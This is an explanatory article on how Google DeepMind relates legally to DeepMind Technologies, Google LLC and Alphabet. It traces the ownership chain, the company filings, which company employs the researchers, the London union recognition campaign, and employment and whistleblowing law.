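# Google DeepMind, Google LLC and Alphabet: who employs the researchers, who owns the infrastructure and who is legally responsible

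## What the names Google DeepMind, Google LLC and Alphabet refer to

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has its headquarters in London and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging two older research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Google LLC is the Delaware company that runs Google's main businesses, such as search and advertising. Alphabet Inc., also a Delaware company, controls Google LLC and is publicly traded.

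Google DeepMind is a set of teams under common management. It includes people who never had any connection with DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company with the registered number 07386350. Reference works usually describe Google DeepMind as a subsidiary, sometimes of Alphabet and sometimes of Google. Quartz, for instance, calls it a laboratory "owned by Alphabet". Other writers treat the name as a trading name of DeepMind Technologies. These descriptions confuse the teams with the company.

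Confusion over these names affects even basic facts. A reference entry may give Google DeepMind's 2024 revenue as £1.33 billion and its headcount as about 6,000. The revenue belongs to DeepMind Technologies, but the 6,000 people cannot be that company's employees, because its directors report that other Alphabet companies employ its workforce.

### Companies, groups and teams

A company is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts, employ people, and sue or be sued in its own name. A company that controls another, normally by holding most or all of its voting shares, is the parent, and the company it controls is the subsidiary. Subsidiaries can have their own subsidiaries, so a company may have several parents above it. The accounts of DeepMind Technologies list Google LLC as an "intermediate parent undertaking" and Alphabet as the "ultimate holding company". The full chain also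 includes other companies.

The group consists of Alphabet and all the companies it controls. Legally, it is not a single firm, though it looks like one because Alphabet publishes one combined set of accounts for it. Individual companies in the group, rather than the group itself, own the buildings and employ the people.

Limited liability is the main reason the separation matters. Shareholders normally risk only the money they have paid, or promised to pay, for their shares. If the company can't pay its debts, its creditors have no general right to collect from the owners, even when the owner is a giant corporation. DeepMind Technologies is a private company limited by shares. It has issued one share, with a face value of £0.0001, and the holder has paid for it in full. By default, then, that shareholder owes the company's creditors nothing further. Google LLC has given the directors a written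 assurance that it will support the company financially for at least twelve months from the approval of the 2024 accounts. This assurance is useful because parent companies don't automatically pay their subsidiaries' debts.

A business unit is different from a company. Managers create it by deciding who works on what and who reports to whom. It may cover one whole company, cover part of one, or span several.

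In an invented example, Harbour plc owns all the shares in two companies, Harbour Boats in Hull and Harbour Engines in Rotterdam, each with twenty engineers. The chief executive of Harbour plc puts all forty into a team called Harbour Lab, with a single director, logo and list of projects. Newspapers write about Harbour Lab as if it were a firm, but it can't own anything, so when the team needs a test tank, one of the companies has to buy it. An engineer at Harbour Boats who hasn't been paid can claim her wages from that company, even if her boss works for Harbour Engines. If Harbour Engines fails to pay a supplier, the supplier can't ordinarily collect from Harbour Boats or Harbour plc, however closely the engineers work together. If the chief executive breaks up the team, neither company needs a new owner, new directors or a new name.

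### From 2010 to 2023

DeepMind began as a company under another name. Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, the entry in Britain's official register of companies, records that it was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and renamed on 15 November, which is why some reference works date the founding to September and others to November. The first director was a Cambridge solicitor. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and one of DeepMind's three founders, took over from him on 7 December. The other two founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, joined the board a year later.

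Google Brain was a research group inside Google from the start. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, co-founded it in California in 2011.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind. Daily Research News, in *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014), put the price at between $400 million and $500 million, while Reuters, in *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*, put it at around $650 million. The Companies House list of officers shows that all six directors of the legal entity Google bought, including the three founders, resigned on 24 January 2014, two days before Google publicly confirmed the deal. Three new directors replaced them the same day: a London solicitor, a corporate director in Dublin, and Kenneth Yi, an attorney whose address is Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

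Hassabis continued to run the laboratory from London, but as of November 2025 he had been off the board of DeepMind Technologies for more than a decade. Its two directors at that time were Yi and Valentine Bohan, a business executive in Dublin.

Some histories say the company took the name Google DeepMind for about two years after the sale. If so, it used the name only as branding, since Companies House lists Friars 2022 Limited as its only former name.

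Google acquired DeepMind in 2014. Alphabet was created in October 2015, in a reorganisation that made Google a subsidiary of a new holding company, a company whose main business is owning others. DeepMind came under Alphabet only then, so Quartz is wrong to write that Alphabet acquired it in 2014. The error is small, but it is typical of how freely writers swap the three names.

On 20 April 2023, Hassabis (2023) announced the merger with Google Brain in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, telling his staff that DeepMind and "the Brain team from Google Research" would combine into "a single, focused unit". The Next Web quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google". Alba and Love (2023) also reported, in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, that Google had consolidated its research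 groups into one unit.

Hassabis's memo mostly describes who would work with whom. Eli Collins would join the leadership team as head of product, and Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership and report to Koray Kavukcuoglu. A new Scientific Board would oversee the unit's research. This board is a committee of researchers, separate from the board of directors that company law requires. Hassabis did not mention a new company, a sale of shares or a change of employer. Reuters still called Google DeepMind a "business unit" in August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took over its daily management and Hassabis became its chairman.

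### How the merger could have "no impact"

DeepMind Technologies is a British company and has to file annual accounts. In the accounts for 2024, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, the directors covered the merger in two sentences. They noted that teams from DeepMind and Google Brain had come together during 2023, and added, "This internal alignment of priorities had no impact on the operations of the company." The accounts for 2023, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), contain nearly the same words.

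Hassabis wrote in his memo that the merger was going to "create the next wave of world-changing breakthroughs". His statement and the directors' can both be true, because he was writing about the laboratory and they were writing about company number 07386350, for which very little had changed.

DeepMind Technologies carries out research and development for other companies in the group, which pay it a fee. DeepMind's *Directors' Report* (2021) confirms that it was already doing such work in 2020, before the merger. Yi and Bohan were its directors before April 2023 and remained so afterwards. In 2023 and 2024, Google LLC backed the company financially and other Alphabet companies supplied its workforce. The directors state that it had no branches outside the United Kingdom in either year, so Google DeepMind's research centres in North America and continental Europe were not foreign offices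 of DeepMind Technologies.

The 2023 change resembles the Harbour case, where the chief executive can pool forty engineers under one director while Harbour Boats carries on the same business with the same owner and board. Managers rearranged teams in 2023, but the company kept its name and both its directors. In 2014, by contrast, the company got a new owner and, within a day, an entirely new set of directors.

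However, the company's turnover, which is what other group companies paid it for research, rose 41% in the year of the merger, from £1,081 million in 2022 to £1,527 million in 2023, before falling to £1,325 million in 2024. DeepMind's directors attributed the rise in the company's 2023 expenses to staff costs and did not connect it with the merger. The two may have been unrelated, since Google had plenty of other reasons to spend more on AI that year. But the accounts don't give enough detail to rule out a connection, and it would be a little surprising if such a large reorganisation had no effect on how much research the group ordered from its British company. The claim of "no impact on the operations" is easier to believe about the kind of business the company does than about the amount.

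The sentence also has less authority than the numbers because it comes from the strategic report, where the directors describe the business in their own words. Ernst & Young, the auditor, states that its opinion on the financial statements does not cover that report. The auditor did read the report, judged it consistent with the financial statements and found no material misstatement in it, but this is a weaker check than an audit. The directors' description is credible mostly because the surrounding facts fit it, including the public list of directors.

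Google DeepMind is therefore not a subsidiary in company law, though calling it one in conversation is harmless. The distinction matters when a job, a patent, a fine or a lawsuit depends on naming the right company. Those cases require more exact questions. Who owns DeepMind Technologies, and through which companies in between? Who employs the researchers? Who pays for their work, and who owns what they invent? Who owns the machines that train the models? Who decides what the laboratory does, given that its leaders need not sit on the board of any company with DeepMind in its name? Which company must answer to a regulator or a court when a model causes harm? Company law does not require the same company to be the answer to every question.

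## The chain of ownership from Alphabet to DeepMind Technologies

Alphabet owns DeepMind Technologies through at least three other companies. From the top down, the known links are:

Alphabet Inc. → XXVI Holdings Inc. → Google LLC → DeepMind Holdings Limited → DeepMind Technologies Limited

The first three are Delaware companies and the last two are British. More companies may sit between Google LLC and DeepMind Holdings. A filing at the US Supreme Court proves the upper half of the chain, and accounts filed in London prove the lower half.

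### The American half

Google LLC is a subsidiary of XXVI Holdings, which is a subsidiary of Alphabet, according to a form that Google's lawyer signed on 24 August 2026 (Google, 2026). At the time, a company called US Patent No. 7,679,637 LLC was asking the Supreme Court to hear its case against Google LLC. American courts require such statements so that judges can check whether they own shares in a party or its parents. The form is good evidence because it is recent and a lawyer who misleads the court risks a penalty. It doesn't give ownership percentages, though, and the word "subsidiary" doesn't rule out another company in between.

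Google added that no publicly traded company holds more than 10% of Alphabet's stock. Votes are less evenly spread than shares. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) lists 5,822 million Class A shares, 837 million Class B shares and 5,438 million Class C shares as of late January 2026. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C none, so Class B shares carry about 59% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares.

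Alphabet set up XXVI Holdings in 2017 to finish the reorganisation it had announced in 2015. Alphabet had presented Waymo, its self-driving car business, and other ventures as siblings of Google, but they were still legally Google's subsidiaries, according to Benton Institute's *Alphabet Wraps Up Reorganization With a New Company Called XXVI*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Alphabet planned for XXVI Holdings to own the equity of each Alphabet company, including Google. At the same time, Google Inc. became Google LLC.

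Alphabet called the change a "legal formality", Li reported in *Waymo & Other Bets to legally become Alphabet subsidiaries*. For the people working at Waymo, it probably was. But shares in a subsidiary are an asset of the parent, and the parent's creditors can make claims on them. While Google owned Waymo, someone with a large enough unpaid claim against Google could have tried to seize its Waymo shares. Once XXVI Holdings owned Waymo, Google's creditors could no longer seize those shares.

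DeepMind Technologies stayed below Google, as its accounts for 2023 and 2024 show.

### The British half

DeepMind Holdings Limited owned all of DeepMind Technologies at the end of 2024, according to the notes to DeepMind's financial statements for that year. The notes also describe Google LLC as an "intermediate parent undertaking". Ernst & Young audited the notes, so both statements are better supported than the directors' remarks about the Google Brain merger.

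British company law uses "undertaking" to mean a company, partnership or similar body. An "intermediate parent undertaking" sits between the direct owner and the company at the top, so the phrase means that DeepMind Technologies is below Google LLC. DeepMind Technologies is still a subsidiary of Alphabet, because a subsidiary of a subsidiary counts as one, but it isn't a sister company of Google.

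DeepMind Holdings dates from 2019. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)* shows that its officers took up their posts on 30 August that year. Its directors at the time were a Google attorney and a regional controller in Dublin.

The accounts of DeepMind Technologies name its direct owner, DeepMind Holdings, and the company at the top of the group, Alphabet, but they do not show who owns DeepMind Holdings. They mention Google LLC only because it promised financial support, and they omit XXVI Holdings, which is certainly in the chain, so other companies could be missing too. Google LLC might own DeepMind Holdings directly, or there might be several companies between them. The owner of DeepMind Holdings is most likely to be named in that company's own accounts, in the note equivalent to the one where DeepMind Technologies names its direct owner.

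The gap in the ownership chain hardly matters for control, because Google LLC and Alphabet are in charge whichever companies fill it. It matters more for tracing money. DeepMind Technologies paid its shareholder, DeepMind Holdings, a dividend of £175 million in 2023, and its accounts don't show whether DeepMind Holdings kept the money or passed it up the chain, or to whom.

### The Irish owner before 2019

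Google originally held DeepMind Technologies through an Irish company. DeepMind's accounts for 2014, the year of the purchase, list Google Ireland Holdings as the sole owner and Google Inc. as the ultimate parent. After Alphabet was created, it replaced Google Inc. as the ultimate parent in the 2015 accounts, but Google Ireland Holdings remained the sole owner.

Google Ireland Holdings was an unlimited company, so there was no cap on what its shareholders might owe if it failed. Companies accept that risk partly for privacy, because Irish law exempted many unlimited companies from publishing accounts. The Irish Times' *Google Ireland turnover rises to €18.3bn on increased ad revenue* notes that Google Ireland Holdings, the direct parent of Google Ireland, did not publish any. Anyone tracing DeepMind's ownership in those years could identify its immediate parent but learn almost nothing about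 that company's finances.

On 4 November 2019, DeepMind Holdings became the registered controller of DeepMind Technologies. Around the same time, Google Ireland Holdings waived its loans to the company, according to DeepMind's 2019 accounts, and the company transferred intellectual property to another part of the group.

In the 2019 accounts, the directors referred to Google Ireland Holdings as "a related company". In the accounts for 2023, DeepMind (2024) defines related companies as the companies in the Alphabet group, which includes parents. If the directors meant the same thing in 2019, Google Ireland Holdings may have dropped out of the chain, or it may still have been a parent but moved up a step, into the gap above DeepMind Holdings.

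DeepMind Holdings briefly had a second company under it, DeepMind Labs Limited. Its Companies House entry shows that it was formed on 30 August 2019, the day the officers of DeepMind Holdings took up their posts. It was limited by guarantee, a form common among charities and research bodies. Such a company has no shares, and its members promise to contribute a fixed sum if it fails. Alphabet was its first registered controller, and DeepMind Holdings took over that role in November 2019, according to the filing list in Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*. DeepMind Labs went into voluntary liquidation in June 2023 and ceased to exist in March 2025.

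### Why the control register shows Alphabet leaving

Since April 2016, British law has required most companies to register the "people with significant control" over them. The term covers anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or has significant influence in some other way. Parliament wanted to reveal the people behind shell companies, but when a company belongs to a large listed group, its register usually lists another company.

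Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists Alphabet and DeepMind Holdings as successively holding at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. Alphabet's entry runs from 6 April 2016 to 4 November 2019, when its status changes to "Ceased". The entry for DeepMind Holdings starts that day and was still active in 2024.

Alphabet had control before its entry began in 2016 and kept it after the entry ended in 2019. The entry began on 6 April 2016 because the register opened that day. It ended because of how the law requires companies to search for a controller.

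The search moves up from the company one owner at a time and stops at the first controlling company that either has to disclose its own controllers under British rules or has shares trading on a recognised market such as Nasdaq. It passes over unlisted foreign companies. In 2016 the company directly above DeepMind Technologies was Google Ireland Holdings, which was Irish and unlisted. The Google companies above it were American and also unlisted, so the search continued up to Alphabet, which trades on Nasdaq. After November 2019 the company directly above DeepMind Technologies was DeepMind Holdings, which is British and has to disclose its own controllers, so the search ended there.

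The Companies House entry for Google Health UK Limited, another British company in the group, also lists Alphabet and none of the companies in between. By the same rule, the entry for DeepMind Holdings should list Alphabet too.

Google LLC will therefore not appear on the register as DeepMind's controller while the present arrangement lasts, even though it is a parent according to the accounts. The register also records holdings only in broad bands, the highest being "75% or more", so the exact figure of 100% comes from the accounts. Filings listed on CorpSignals, a private data site, indicate how current the entry is. They include an update to DeepMind Holdings' details in October 2024 and a confirmation statement of September 2025 with no changes.

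### Why Alphabet's own list leaves DeepMind out

Listed American companies attach a list of subsidiaries to their annual reports as Exhibit 21. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026) lists only Google LLC, XXVI Holdings Inc. and Alphabet Capital US LLC, all Delaware companies. It does not include DeepMind Technologies or DeepMind Holdings.

The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of listed companies, allow this. Alphabet may omit subsidiaries if all the omitted ones, "considered in the aggregate as a single subsidiary", would not be significant. A subsidiary, taken together with any companies below it, is significant if it meets one of three tests:

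- **Investment:** the rest of the group has invested in it, or lent it, more than 10% of the group's total assets.
- **Assets:** its assets come to more than 10% of the group's total.
- **Income:** its pre-tax profit or loss is more than 10% of the group's, and so, in most cases, is its revenue.

The asset and income tests exclude dealings between group companies, which makes DeepMind Technologies very small by both measures. All its turnover comes from other group companies, so its revenue under the test is roughly nil. At the end of 2024 it had total assets of £687 million, but other group companies owed it £459 million of that. Nearly all of the remaining £228 million was tax it expected to recover or save. Alphabet has hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, so a company needs tens of billions of dollars in assets to pass the 10% mark.

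It is less obvious how all the omitted companies *together* can stay under 10%, given the size of Google's business abroad, and Alphabet's exhibit contains no calculation. Perhaps Alphabet treats most of them as part of Google LLC, because a significant subsidiary is defined to include its own subsidiaries. The list is a poor guide to what Alphabet owns, and it does not measure the importance of a subsidiary's research. A laboratory could invent the group's most valuable technology and still fail every test if other companies in the group held the assets and collected the revenue.

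### Isomorphic Labs, a company with outside owners

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design medicines, grew out of DeepMind in 2021 and drew on the work behind AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis is its founder and chief executive. Unlike DeepMind Technologies, it has sold shares to investors outside the group.

Thrive Capital, an American investment firm, led Isomorphic Labs' first outside funding round in 2025, which raised $600 million, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). Thrive also led the $2.1 billion round that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in May 2026. New investors in the second round included MGX of Abu Dhabi, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, so the British government now has a stake in a company that came out of DeepMind.

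On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion in its next round, led by the venture capital firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with Alphabet continuing to invest. Taylor (2026) noted in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* that this was the company's second multibillion-dollar round in six months. The three rounds total $7.7 billion, but some of that came from Alphabet itself and from two of its investment funds, GV and CapitalG.

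The announcements don't give the size of anyone's stake. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 lists Isomorphic Labs among its Other Bets, the heading for its non-Google businesses. That suggests Alphabet still controlled the company at the end of that year, but the report gives no percentage. It is unclear whether Alphabet kept a majority after Isomorphic Labs sold so many new shares in 2026. The announcements also don't show which Alphabet company holds the shares. Under the 2017 plan it would be XXVI Holdings, which would put Isomorphic Labs beside Google LLC rather than below it.

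Google LLC is the parent of DeepMind Technologies, even though Alphabet reports the development of its frontier AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", a line for costs that it doesn't assign to Google or to the Other Bets. Alphabet uses this heading to classify spending, and it doesn't make DeepMind Technologies a direct subsidiary of Alphabet. Alphabet describes the Other Bets as independent companies, some of which have their own boards with independent members.

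Outside shareholders change how a company can deal with the rest of its group. If Google LLC paid DeepMind Technologies too little for its research, one wholly owned company would gain what another lost, and Alphabet's shareholders would be about as well off as before, apart from tax. If Isomorphic Labs sold its discoveries to Google too cheaply, Thrive, Temasek and the British government would lose money and have good reason to object. Hassabis has a senior role at both Isomorphic Labs and Google DeepMind. DeepMind Technologies has only one share, which DeepMind Holdings owns, so an outsider who wants a stake in the company has to buy shares in Alphabet, which also carry a stake in everything else Alphabet owns.

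## Which company employs the researchers

DeepMind Technologies has two directors and offices, but no staff of its own. Its workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", according to its statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. The directors don't name those companies. The employer is almost certainly Google UK Limited, Google's British operating company, in Britain and Google LLC in the United States, though the evidence for both is partly indirect.

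The directors' statement comes from the unaudited strategic report, but the audited notes support it. DeepMind reported staff costs of about £1.01 billion for 2024, and the same figure for staff recharges, which are bills from other group companies. Allowing for rounding, staff costs from any other source were less than £100,000. The figures for 2023 match just as closely. Ernst & Young considered whether managers might manipulate these payroll recharges, and tested how the company had calculated them.

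In a note on carbon emissions in the same accounts, the directors mention business travel by "the Company's employees and candidates", which suggests that DeepMind Technologies has its own employees. The phrase is probably standard wording for environmental reports, and it is weak evidence compared with a billion pounds of matching figures. Elsewhere, the directors list their dependence on other companies as a business risk, because DeepMind Technologies can't do its research if those companies fail to attract and keep talented people.

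A research subsidiary can employ its own staff. OpenAI's British company also does research for its American parent for a fee, and it had an average of 110 employees in 2025, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The company reported £258 million of staff costs, mostly in shares.

### When the arrangement began

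The directors made the statement about the workforce in DeepMind's accounts for every year from 2019 through 2024, and possibly earlier. In the autumn of 2019, the company moved intellectual property to another part of the group and got a new direct owner, but these changes do not by themselves show that the staff moved too.

A change in reporting law better explains the date. In the later accounts, the sentence appears under the heading "Our people" in the section 172 statement, where the directors explain how they have considered employees, suppliers and others. Large British companies had to start publishing these statements for financial years beginning in 2019, so the directors may have had no occasion to write the sentence before then.

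The results for 2018 suggest that the staff were already on another company's payroll. eFinancialCareers (2019) put DeepMind's wage bill at £105 million in 2016, £200 million in 2017 and £400 million in 2018, and noted that the company didn't disclose how many people it employed. British companies normally have to give their average number of employees in the notes to their accounts. It is more likely that DeepMind had no employees to count than that it left out such a basic figure, especially as the 2024 accounts also report large staff costs and no headcount. The staff therefore probably moved to the other payroll before 2019 and after Google bought the company in 2014, but the accounts for 2018 to 2020 don't show which year.

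The directors approved the 2024 accounts in July 2025, so their statement is now more than a year old. Any change should appear in the 2025 accounts, which were due on 30 September 2026, according to Companies House.

### The likely employer in each country

Several pieces of evidence suggest that Google UK Limited employs the researchers in Britain. In its 2024 statement, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the company says that it has employees and provides "marketing and research and development services" to the rest of the group. When two unions sought to represent Google DeepMind's London staff in 2026, they wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK. Google turned them down, but did not say in its public reply that they had written to the wrong employer. The same unions had already brought a case against Google UK Limited.

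This evidence is weaker than an employment contract. Google UK's statement doesn't mention DeepMind, and the directors of DeepMind Technologies wrote of "companies" in the plural, so some people in London may work for another company in the group, perhaps on loan from abroad. Much of a senior researcher's pay comes in Alphabet shares, which Alphabet awards under its own plan, so a researcher can have an employment contract with one company and a share agreement with Alphabet.

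In the United States, the Google Brain researchers already worked for Google before the merger, and DeepMind Technologies has no foreign branches, so it is unlikely to employ anyone in California. Visa records are consistent with this. An employer that wants to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa has to file a form with the Department of Labor under its legal name, and Google files as Google LLC. The public records list a job title and a place of work but not the team, so they can't prove who employs every Google DeepMind researcher in the country.

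The evidence is weakest for Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Google has a local company in each country, which probably employs the researchers there. This is an inference from how multinational groups usually work, since a foreign company that hires people directly takes on local payroll and tax duties.

### The union campaign

A British employer recognises a union by agreeing to negotiate with it over the working terms of a particular group of staff. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot and impose recognition. Unite the Union and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) have applied to the committee twice over Google's staff.

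The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), published on 21 November, names Google UK Limited as the employer in the first case. That application can't have led to recognition, because Google still had no recognised union in its British business the following May. It probably covered more employees than the later application. Unite the Union's undated *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also names Google UK Limited and is open to all Google employees in the United Kingdom, whatever their team. If the petition belongs to the first case, the unions first sought recognition across the whole company and then narrowed their aim to the laboratory.

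In May 2026 unions asked for recognition on behalf of at least 1,000 staff tied to Google DeepMind's London office, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. CWU members at DeepMind had backed the move by 98%, but their vote didn't measure support among their colleagues outside the union. The unions' letter gave management ten working days to recognise them or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks.

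Google declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. A spokeswoman called this "a standard next step". She was right about the procedure, since an employer can refuse recognition and still negotiate, and conciliation often comes before a formal application.

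The talks failed. On 12 November 2026 the unions applied to the committee again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as a formality. Google DeepMind spokesman Tom Hewett replied that the company had acted in good faith throughout. Staff expect a ballot in the coming months, but the committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support.

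A third union, Prospect, reached an access agreement with Google that autumn. New rules on union access to workplaces took effect on 30 October, and Prospect can now meet staff at Google's offices and contact them online, Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Google said the agreement was for "Google UK's employees". Prospect can use it to recruit members but not to negotiate pay. The committee generally can't accept an application from the other two unions if Google already recognises another union for some of the same workers, but an access agreement alone doesn't count as recognition.

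### How one laboratory can bargain separately

The unions need to name the right employer, but they don't need to represent everyone who works for it. They propose a bargaining unit, which is the group of workers they would negotiate for. It can cover everyone at a company, at one site or in one kind of job.

The choice of unit can decide whether a union wins recognition. Suppose a company has 6,000 employees, including 1,000 in its laboratory, and 400 of the laboratory's staff belong to a union. The members make up 40% of the laboratory but less than 7% of the company. Under the rules that applied before the Employment Rights Act 2025, the committee could accept an application only if at least 10% of the proposed unit were union members and a majority seemed likely to favour recognition. This union would fail the 10% test if it applied for the whole company, but could have a good chance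 in the laboratory. The 2025 Act loosened these tests but did not remove the advantage of choosing a unit where support is concentrated.

An employer can object to the bargaining unit. If the two sides don't agree, the committee decides whether the unit is appropriate. It gives most weight to whether the unit is compatible with effective management, and also considers the workers' location and characteristics, any existing bargaining arrangements, and the drawbacks of splitting a workforce into many small units.

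Google DeepMind has its own leaders and does a distinct kind of work, which could help the unions by making its staff easier to treat as a group. Google could answer that its pay and holiday policies apply across Google UK, and that negotiating separately for one laboratory would be awkward. Google UK's directors write that they consider major pay decisions from a company, local and regional perspective. Google's argument has some force, though many employers negotiate separately with different groups of staff.

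It is unclear exactly who belongs to the group. In May, Computer Weekly described it as staff tied to the London office. In November, Bot Mutiny described it as roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles" who would qualify for union membership. Any Google employee can already join a union, so Bot Mutiny was presumably describing the bargaining unit. If its description is accurate, some of the laboratory's researchers might be outside the unit and have no vote.

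A union can't bypass the employer by applying for recognition from the organisation that benefits from the work. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain tried this for outsourced staff who worked on the University of London's premises but were employed by a contractor. The union argued that the university effectively controlled their terms and should have to bargain, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2021. By the same reasoning, a union that named DeepMind Technologies, which uses the researchers' work but doesn't employ them, would probably lose before anyone checked how many members it had.

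### Why the unions can't force talks about military contracts

Staff began the campaign over military work. They want Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, and they object to the company's agreement with the Pentagon on classified work. According to Computer Weekly, they also want Google to restore its old pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

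The committee can't order Google to negotiate over most of this. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can agree to discuss more, but the union can't insist on it. Parliament left decisions about customers, products and investment to management. Google would have to negotiate over pay, but it wouldn't have to accept the union's figure. If the two sides couldn't agree on a procedure for their talks, the committee could impose one, and a court could enforce it.

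The board of Google UK consists of a financial controller and a legal director, and the company's managers handle its daily business. These directors and managers can discuss matters such as staff holidays in London, but they are unlikely to decide whether Google sells AI to the Pentagon.

Recognition could still give the campaign some influence. Union representatives would meet management regularly, and a researcher who speaks through a union takes less personal risk than one who complains alone. In a November email to colleagues, the organisers wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They could ask for that in any meeting, but the committee can't order Google to discuss it.

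British law protects a union that organises a strike only if the dispute is between workers and their own employer, and is wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google LLC cancel a contract might meet neither condition if Google UK is the employer. A dispute over whether researchers in London must work on military projects would be more likely to qualify, because it concerns their own duties. The proposed right to refuse work on moral grounds is therefore the most legally useful of the demands, though the committee could not compel talks about it.

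### Dismissal

A researcher employed by Google UK in London and one employed by Google LLC in California might share a manager and work on the same Gemini model. If the manager dismisses both, the London researcher can ask an employment tribunal to decide whether the employer had a fair reason and followed a fair procedure. The California researcher generally has no such right, because American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as they don't break a specific rule, such as the bans on discrimination and retaliation.

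The British right normally begins after two years of service. From 1 January 2027 it will begin after six months. Service with one group company usually counts when an employee moves to another, because the law treats companies under common control as associated employers. A researcher who transferred from DeepMind Technologies to Google UK years ago would not have had to restart the qualifying period.

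Before bringing an employment tribunal claim against her employer, a claimant usually has to contact Acas and name the company or person she intends to sue. If she writes "Google DeepMind", she names a group of teams rather than her employer. Tribunals can correct such mistakes, but they can also reject a claim when the names on the forms don't match, and the time limits are short. The safest name to give is the one on her contract and payslips.

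She would also struggle to show that DeepMind Technologies was her employer just because it used her work. In *James v Greenwich*, a 2008 case about an agency worker at a London council, the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal should infer an employment contract between a worker and the organisation using their work only when this is necessary to explain the relationship. It isn't necessary here, because an ordinary contract with Google UK and an agreement between the two companies to share staff would explain the relationship.

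Which company employs the researchers also matters because an employer can be liable for wrongs that its staff commit at work.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used such clauses for some of its British staff, sometimes for as long as a year, and that people sometimes received pay while they waited. After a year away, much of what an AI researcher knows about current models may be out of date. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

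Google's phrase resembles the legal test. English courts treat a non-compete clause as void unless it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A one-year ban might be reasonable for someone who knows the plans for the next Gemini model but excessive for a junior engineer.

A departing researcher could argue that Google UK, which employs her, has no interest of its own to protect because other companies in the group may own the secrets. This argument would probably fail. In *Beckett Investment Management Group v Hall* (2007), the employees had contracts with a holding company while its subsidiaries dealt with the clients. The Court of Appeal held that the companies' separate legal existence did not defeat a restriction on dealing with those clients. Employers can also draft such restrictions to cover the whole group's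 confidential information.

The researcher's colleague in California is much freer to join a competitor. The state voids nearly all non-compete clauses in employment contracts, and since 2024 its law has done so regardless of where and when the employee signed. A Californian court might therefore side with a London researcher who moves to a laboratory in San Francisco. However, an English court could still enforce the contract under English law, which would matter if she had a home or savings in Britain. Both researchers must still keep Google's trade secrets.

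### Whistleblowers in Britain

British law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. The wrongdoing can be in another country. The law has no separate category for dangerous AI, but a researcher who finds that a model helps users make a biological weapon could probably rely on the health or safety category. A researcher who merely thinks that the laboratory is moving too fast would find it harder to qualify for protection.

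Dismissing someone mainly because of a protected disclosure is unfair, however long they have worked for the employer, and there is no upper limit on compensation. Demoting or otherwise mistreating someone for making a protected disclosure is also unlawful. Any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure has no effect.

A worker who reports a problem is protected most easily if she reports it to her own employer, which for a Google DeepMind researcher in London would seem to be Google UK. She can also report to another company if she reasonably believes that the problem is mainly that company's conduct or responsibility, as she might when it lies with a team in California. A hotline for the whole group can work too if her employer has authorised it, because using it then counts as reporting to the employer. Going to the press is riskier because she must meet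 more conditions to be protected.

When one company supplies a worker to another, the company that receives her can count as her employer for whistleblowing purposes, even if it has no contract with her, if it substantially determines the terms on which she works. In principle, a researcher could use this rule against DeepMind Technologies, but she would need evidence that the company had set her terms. DeepMind Technologies has two directors and no staff, so it is hard to see how it would have done so unless managers on another company's payroll were acting for it.

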